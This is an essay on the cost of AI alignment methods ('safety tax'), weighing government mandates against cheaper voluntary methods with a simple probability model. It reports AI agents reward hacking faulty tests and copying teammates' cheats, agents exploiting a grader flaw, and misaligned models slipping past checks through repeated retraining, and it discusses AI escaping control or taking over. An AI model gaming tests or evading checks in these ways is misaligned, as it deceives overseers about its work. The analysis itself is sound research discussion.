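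Strongly superintelligent systems would be much more dangerous, but Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to have fallen by the time they arrive. Earlier systems would have done a lot of safety research, and developers would have learned to build minds that think safely by design and don't need constant supervision. The worst period is in the middle, when systems are already dangerous but much of that research has not been done.

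Automated research could make this period better or worse, depending on whether it speeds up safety or capability research more. Suppose the next system would take 100 units of work on capability and 20 on safety, a tax of 20%. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, each takes 10 units and the tax rises to 100%. If it instead makes safety research ten times as productive and capability research twice as productive, capability takes 50 units and safety takes 2, so the tax falls to 4%.

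Cotton-Barratt worries that capability research will speed up first, because its results are easier to measure. An AI can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that raise a test score. Safety research depends more on judging whether an idea makes sense before anyone can test it. He expects this disadvantage to fade as AI gets better at such judgements, but he isn't very confident about any of these predictions. One reader gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence would be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe caused by bad reasoning, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. If that reader is right, the tax could stay high for much longer.

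Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also expects trouble around the point where AI overtakes people, because the range of things a system could do, including hiding its actions, "expands radically after that threshold" (quoted in Transformer). That suggests a sudden rise in the tax. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap similarly predicts that methods for containing an AI without trusting it will, at some level of capability, either fail or cost more than the AI's work is worth.

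If the safety tax peaks after human-level AI, the taxes researchers have measured so far are poor guides to how high it will go. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants people to prepare politically for high safety taxes while continuing to make current systems safer. He also hopes AI will help rival companies and countries reach agreements, which would raise the tax they could bear together.

### Passing a solution to competitors

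A company that gets through the peak first is still at risk from the companies behind it. It can offer them its alignment method, but rivals in a close race will refuse one that takes much more compute, and the AI 2040 alignment roadmap puts a high probability on their systems going rogue. If the leader's method takes 30% more compute and the least cautious rival will accept only 12%, the leader has made only its own systems safe. Research that cuts the 30% to 10% would then be very valuable, even though the method already works at 30%.

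According to the roadmap, the tax could also make the leader lose its lead after winning the race in software. For instance, competition might move to advanced manufacturing, where a rival could build faster by taking fewer precautions.

Another option in the roadmap is for the leading company to stop improving its models and let others overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever was ahead, and stepping back would show governments that it took the danger seriously. According to the roadmap, this is very unlikely because chief executives will want to stay in front. Rivals might also fail to apply the methods properly, although the roadmap acknowledges that a company could use this risk as an excuse not to stop.

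Even a cheap method that everybody adopts might not make the world safe. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many rivals have AI systems that faithfully obey them and can improve themselves. Each rival may fear that whoever attacks first will win, and so have a reason to attack. The essay doesn't treat an attack as inevitable, but governments might need an agreement to prevent one even after the alignment tax had fallen to zero.

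### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how beliefs about difficulty and government combine. Its numbers are illustrative, so it can't show which strategy is right.

Let *L* be the chance that developers would pay the required tax by choice, *M* the chance that they would pay it only under a mandate, and *H* the chance that it is too high for either. (Here *M* is a probability, not the highest tax that a mandate could impose.) Let *q* be the chance that governments impose a mandate in time, and *r* the chance that a suitable method is ready when they do. Then

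chance of success = *L* + *M* × *q* × *r*

Suppose *L* is 0.3, *M* is 0.4, *H* is 0.3, *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.2. The chance of success is then 0.324, of which 0.3 comes from *L*. The mandate adds only 0.024 because the chance of having both the law and the method is 6%.

Preparing an expensive method raises *r* by some amount *d*, which improves the chance of success by *Mqd*. Research on cheap methods moves a share *s* of the cases in *M* into *L*, which improves it by

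*s* × *M* × (1 − *qr*)

The bracket is there because a mandate would have rescued some of those cases anyway.

Suppose a funder can use the same budget either to raise *r* from 0.2 to 0.6 or to make a tenth of the cases in *M* cheap enough for voluntary adoption. Then *d* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.1.

| Chance of a timely mandate (*q*) | Gain from preparing expensive methods | Gain from making methods cheaper |
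|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.036 |

Preparation wins if the chance of a mandate is above about 24%. The exact break-even point is

*q* = *s* ÷ (*d* + *sr*)

*M* doesn't appear in this formula, because both gains are proportional to it. Someone who becomes more pessimistic and moves some probability from *L* to *M* should therefore value both kinds of research more, but has no new reason to prefer one over the other.

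The break-even chance depends heavily on *s* and *d*, which nobody has measured. If the same budget could move a fifth of the cases into *L*, the break-even chance would rise from 24% to 45%. Two funders who agree about politics could therefore choose different strategies if they disagree about how productive each kind of research is.

Research can also move cases from *H* to *M*, either by finding a method where none would have worked or by reducing the cost of a method from impossibly high to very high. Moving a share *t* of *H* raises the chance of success by *tHqr*. With *q* at 0.3 and *t* at 0.1, the gain is 0.0018 if *r* is 0.2 and 0.0054 if *r* is 0.6. Both gains are small because those cases still need both a mandate and a finished method. If preparation also produced the larger gain, the break-even chance of a mandate would fall from 24% to about 22%.

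Campaigning for a mandate similarly achieves more if researchers have done their preparation. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.008 to the chance of success when *r* is 0.2, but three times as much, 0.024, when *r* is 0.6. A reader of *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, argued that early work might be used because governments in a hurry will ask the relevant experts what to do, and those experts are likely to be the people writing plans now.

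### How the strategies affect each other

The model assumes that the chance of a mandate doesn't depend on difficulty, but if alignment is hard, there should be more failures that alarm governments and make a mandate more likely. Suppose the chance of a mandate is 20% overall, but 30% if the required tax falls in *M* and about 13% otherwise. A funder who used the overall figure would choose cheap methods. The right figure is 30%, because a mandate to use an alignment method makes a difference only in *M*, and at 30% preparing for a mandate is the better choice.

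Relying on failures to prompt a mandate helps only if the failures are visible, early and small enough to survive. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company telling him that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered that the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. A model that hid its aims well would give no warning. Amodei describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

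Cheap methods might also make a mandate less likely. If developers fix the visible faults, governments may conclude that companies have the problem under control. Suppose making methods cheaper lowers *q* from 0.3 to 0.25. If *r* is 0.2, the gain from cheaper methods falls only from 0.038 to 0.034, since the mandate probably wouldn't have achieved much. If *r* is 0.6, the gain falls from 0.033 to 0.022. Reassuring governments does more damage when an expensive method is ready for them to impose. The damage would be greatest if cheap methods worked well until just before the peak, because governments would relax at about the time they needed to act.

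But a lower tax makes a mandate easier to agree on and enforce. If this raises *q* by more than reassurance lowers it, work on cheap methods also helps the strategy of preparing for a mandate.

Preparation can also make a mandate more likely, as it did when Congress could name the device that would have prevented the Chatsworth crash. If preparation raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.4 as well as raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain would be 0.072 instead of 0.048.

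The net effect of cheap methods on politics could be good or bad, and nobody has good evidence about its size. Cheap methods are also less valuable if developers respond by building riskier models. The case for preparing expensive methods may wrongly assume that those methods will still work on the systems that exist by the time there is a law.

### Researchers who expect cheap methods to go far

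Leike is optimistic partly because he doesn't think his team has to align a superintelligence. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says the team only needs to build a model that matches it at alignment research and that it can trust to do the research well. People should be able to check the model's work because the work is in their own field. Many copies of the model could then look for ways to align smarter systems. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, Leike hopes that today's cheap methods will last until automated safety research can lower the peak.

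Some of this automation has already happened. By January 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts that researchers check for misbehaviour. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Progress has been slower on tasks that call for judgement and have no reliable score. Leike's team spent much of its 2025 oversight research trying to improve models at these tasks, with little success. To get round this, he suggests that models could try many ideas, including bad ones, and people could pick out the interesting results. The models could then repeat the best experiments many times.

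One reader raised the serious objection that scientists catch one another's errors because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of a single model will tend to make the same ones. Repeating an experiment will catch a fluke, but not a misjudgement that every copy shares about what the result means. Sending the difficult judgements to people would also be hard, because even routine research involves many small decisions about what to measure and which oddities to mention. Using models from several companies might help if their mistakes were different enough.

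Leike also mentions that it would be easy to train an equally capable but evil version of Claude. Simple training can steer a model toward good or harmful behavior, so even an alignment tax close to zero doesn't protect against a developer who wants a harmful model.

Others have gone further than Leike. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures, because progress is smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, then a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more progress.

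If they are right, *L* is large and neither strategy can add much. With *M* at 0.1, the gains at a 30% chance of a mandate fall to 0.012 for preparation and 0.009 for cheap methods. But a 5% chance of extinction is still far larger than the risks people accept from other technologies, so even these gains would be worth a lot of money.

People who expect very different futures often agree about how well aligned current models are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's own staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Christiano, who set a strict standard for cheap methods years ago, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". The disagreement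 is mostly about whether the success with current models will carry over to better ones.

### Cheating among groups of agents

Current methods may also be less reliable than tests of single models suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited code designed specially to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

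When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's work, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against other agents copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

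Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. Agents may take the accepted label to mean that cheating is allowed, and many mentioned the label in their reasoning. The record also gives them a program that passes, which no honest solution could do. This would explain why so many copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record.

The safety methods would have looked adequate to a company that had tested only single agents. The agents in teams had the same weights as the single agents. To find the problem, a company would have to test whole groups, and a test with 16 agents needs roughly 16 times as much compute as a test with one. The required tax is therefore higher than single-agent tests suggest.

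Even so, the results don't show that the tax is more than companies would pay voluntarily. At least one commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted the pressure completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although the study can't show which part of its training was responsible or what that cost. Vaid also suggests fairly cheap precautions, such as accepting a program only after it has passed hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team.

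The experiments were narrow. Most used a single OpenAI model, the researcher usually planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when those networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour in a group of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The agents had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

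It is harder to tell how far cheating spread between agents during the attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the unauthorised message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have brought misbehaving agents together more than it corrupted honest ones. Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, says researchers still know very little about how agents behave in groups.

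### Catching mistakes and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for the case where alignment is neither trivial nor hopeless. The developer trains a model with ordinary methods, then examines it in several independent ways, such as studying its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If anything seems wrong, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and repeats the process if necessary.

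The essay expresses hope that about half a dozen good checks would catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human ability. It also acknowledges that repeated attempts could make the checks less reliable, because a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may eventually get either an aligned model or one whose faults the checks can't detect.

How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the checks together pass every aligned model and 1% of misaligned ones. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps trying until a model passes.

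| Chance that one attempt produces an aligned model | Average number of attempts | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The checks are equally good in every row. When alignment is fairly easy, the developer needs one extra attempt and can trust the result. When it is very hard, the developer needs 50 attempts, and the final model is as likely as not to be misaligned. These figures are also based on the assumption that the checks don't get worse with use. If the developer adjusts the training after each failure, later models may be better at getting past the checks.

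The essay's strategy could therefore be cheap or expensive, and the developer may not know which before starting. The essay acknowledges that alignment could turn out to be slow and costly, since each new attempt might mean throwing away a large part of an expensive training run. In that case, the strategy could succeed only if competitors and regulators left developers enough time, so it would come close to needing a mandate.

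According to the essay, the strategy probably won't work forever either. Systems much better than people at reasoning about safety might get round the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. Like Leike, Anthropic hopes that trustworthy AI researchers will have found better methods by then. If the peak comes soon after human-level AI, they may have very little time to do so.

### Researchers who want governments to act

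Russell thinks companies will not voluntarily take on the burden that safety requires, however worried their leaders are. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell believes the head of every major AI company would like to "disarm", but that any who did so alone would lose out to competitors and investors would remove them. Russell blames governments for letting the race continue.

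In the conversation Gardels describes, Russell says Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop if everyone else would. This is good evidence that *M* isn't zero. If they mean it, there is a cost their companies would refuse to bear alone but would accept under a rule that bound everybody.

Russell is also pessimistic about how much time is left. He says most people he talks to think AI will escape human control before researchers learn how to control it, and that company staff even say they aren't really working on the problem. That last claim seems too strong, given how much alignment research OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but it may be closer to the truth for systems far more capable than people.

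On these assumptions, *M* is large and *q* is small unless something changes governments' minds. The model would then favour cheap methods over preparation at first, but raising *q* would also be very valuable. This fits well with Russell's efforts, which included going to an international summit in India in February 2026 to persuade governments to take the danger seriously. His call for regulation would be more persuasive if somebody had a method that regulators could require, and the research centre he founded works on AI that is provably beneficial to people.

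Greenblatt also thinks that how hard people try makes an enormous difference, accounting for about 68 percentage points of takeover risk between his best and worst plans. The effort companies would make by choice belongs in *L* and the rest belongs in *M*, which leaves very little for *H*. This makes a mandate extremely valuable, but Greenblatt still gives priority to Plans C and D, which companies can carry out without one.

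The AI 2040 alignment roadmap assumes that the leading company is willing to slow down for several months, and still says that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result. Most companies probably wouldn't accept even a few months' delay, so the roadmap implies that safety will require more than nearly any developer would accept when it matters most.

The AI Futures Project shares much of this pessimism about racing but is more willing to plan for an international agreement. People would still have very powerful AI during its proposed delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the economy roughly doubling every year during the slowdown, with only 8% of Americans still in paid work by the mid-2030s. If this is realistic, growth would be slower than without a delay but still very fast, and governments might accept a longer delay than people assume.

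### If no affordable method will work

A few researchers think the required tax is higher than developers or governments would accept. Yudkowsky fears that developers will not have time to learn from their mistakes before AI becomes too powerful. Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any such number a wild guess and considers a catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Yampolskiy would expect expensive alignment methods to fail and LeCun would consider them unnecessary, so neither would see much use in preparing them.

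If *H* is 0.95, *M* is 0.04 and the chance of a mandate is 30%, preparing an expensive method adds only about 0.005 to the chance of success, and making methods cheaper about 0.004. Governments could instead stop anyone from building the most capable systems. Companies would lose everything those systems could have earned, but governments wouldn't have to wait for an alignment method.

A ban would still need preparation, but it would use the same inspections and capability tests as a long delay for alignment research. Researchers can therefore work on both without knowing whether alignment is merely expensive or impossible in the time available.

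Someone who is almost certain that no affordable method will work for superintelligence could reasonably oppose a cheap method even if it works well today. If the method makes a model pleasant and obedient, it becomes harder to persuade governments to ban the model's successors, and the model brings in money that companies can spend on building them. This argument is much weaker for anyone less certain, because the same method may keep the first automated researchers honest while they look for a better one.
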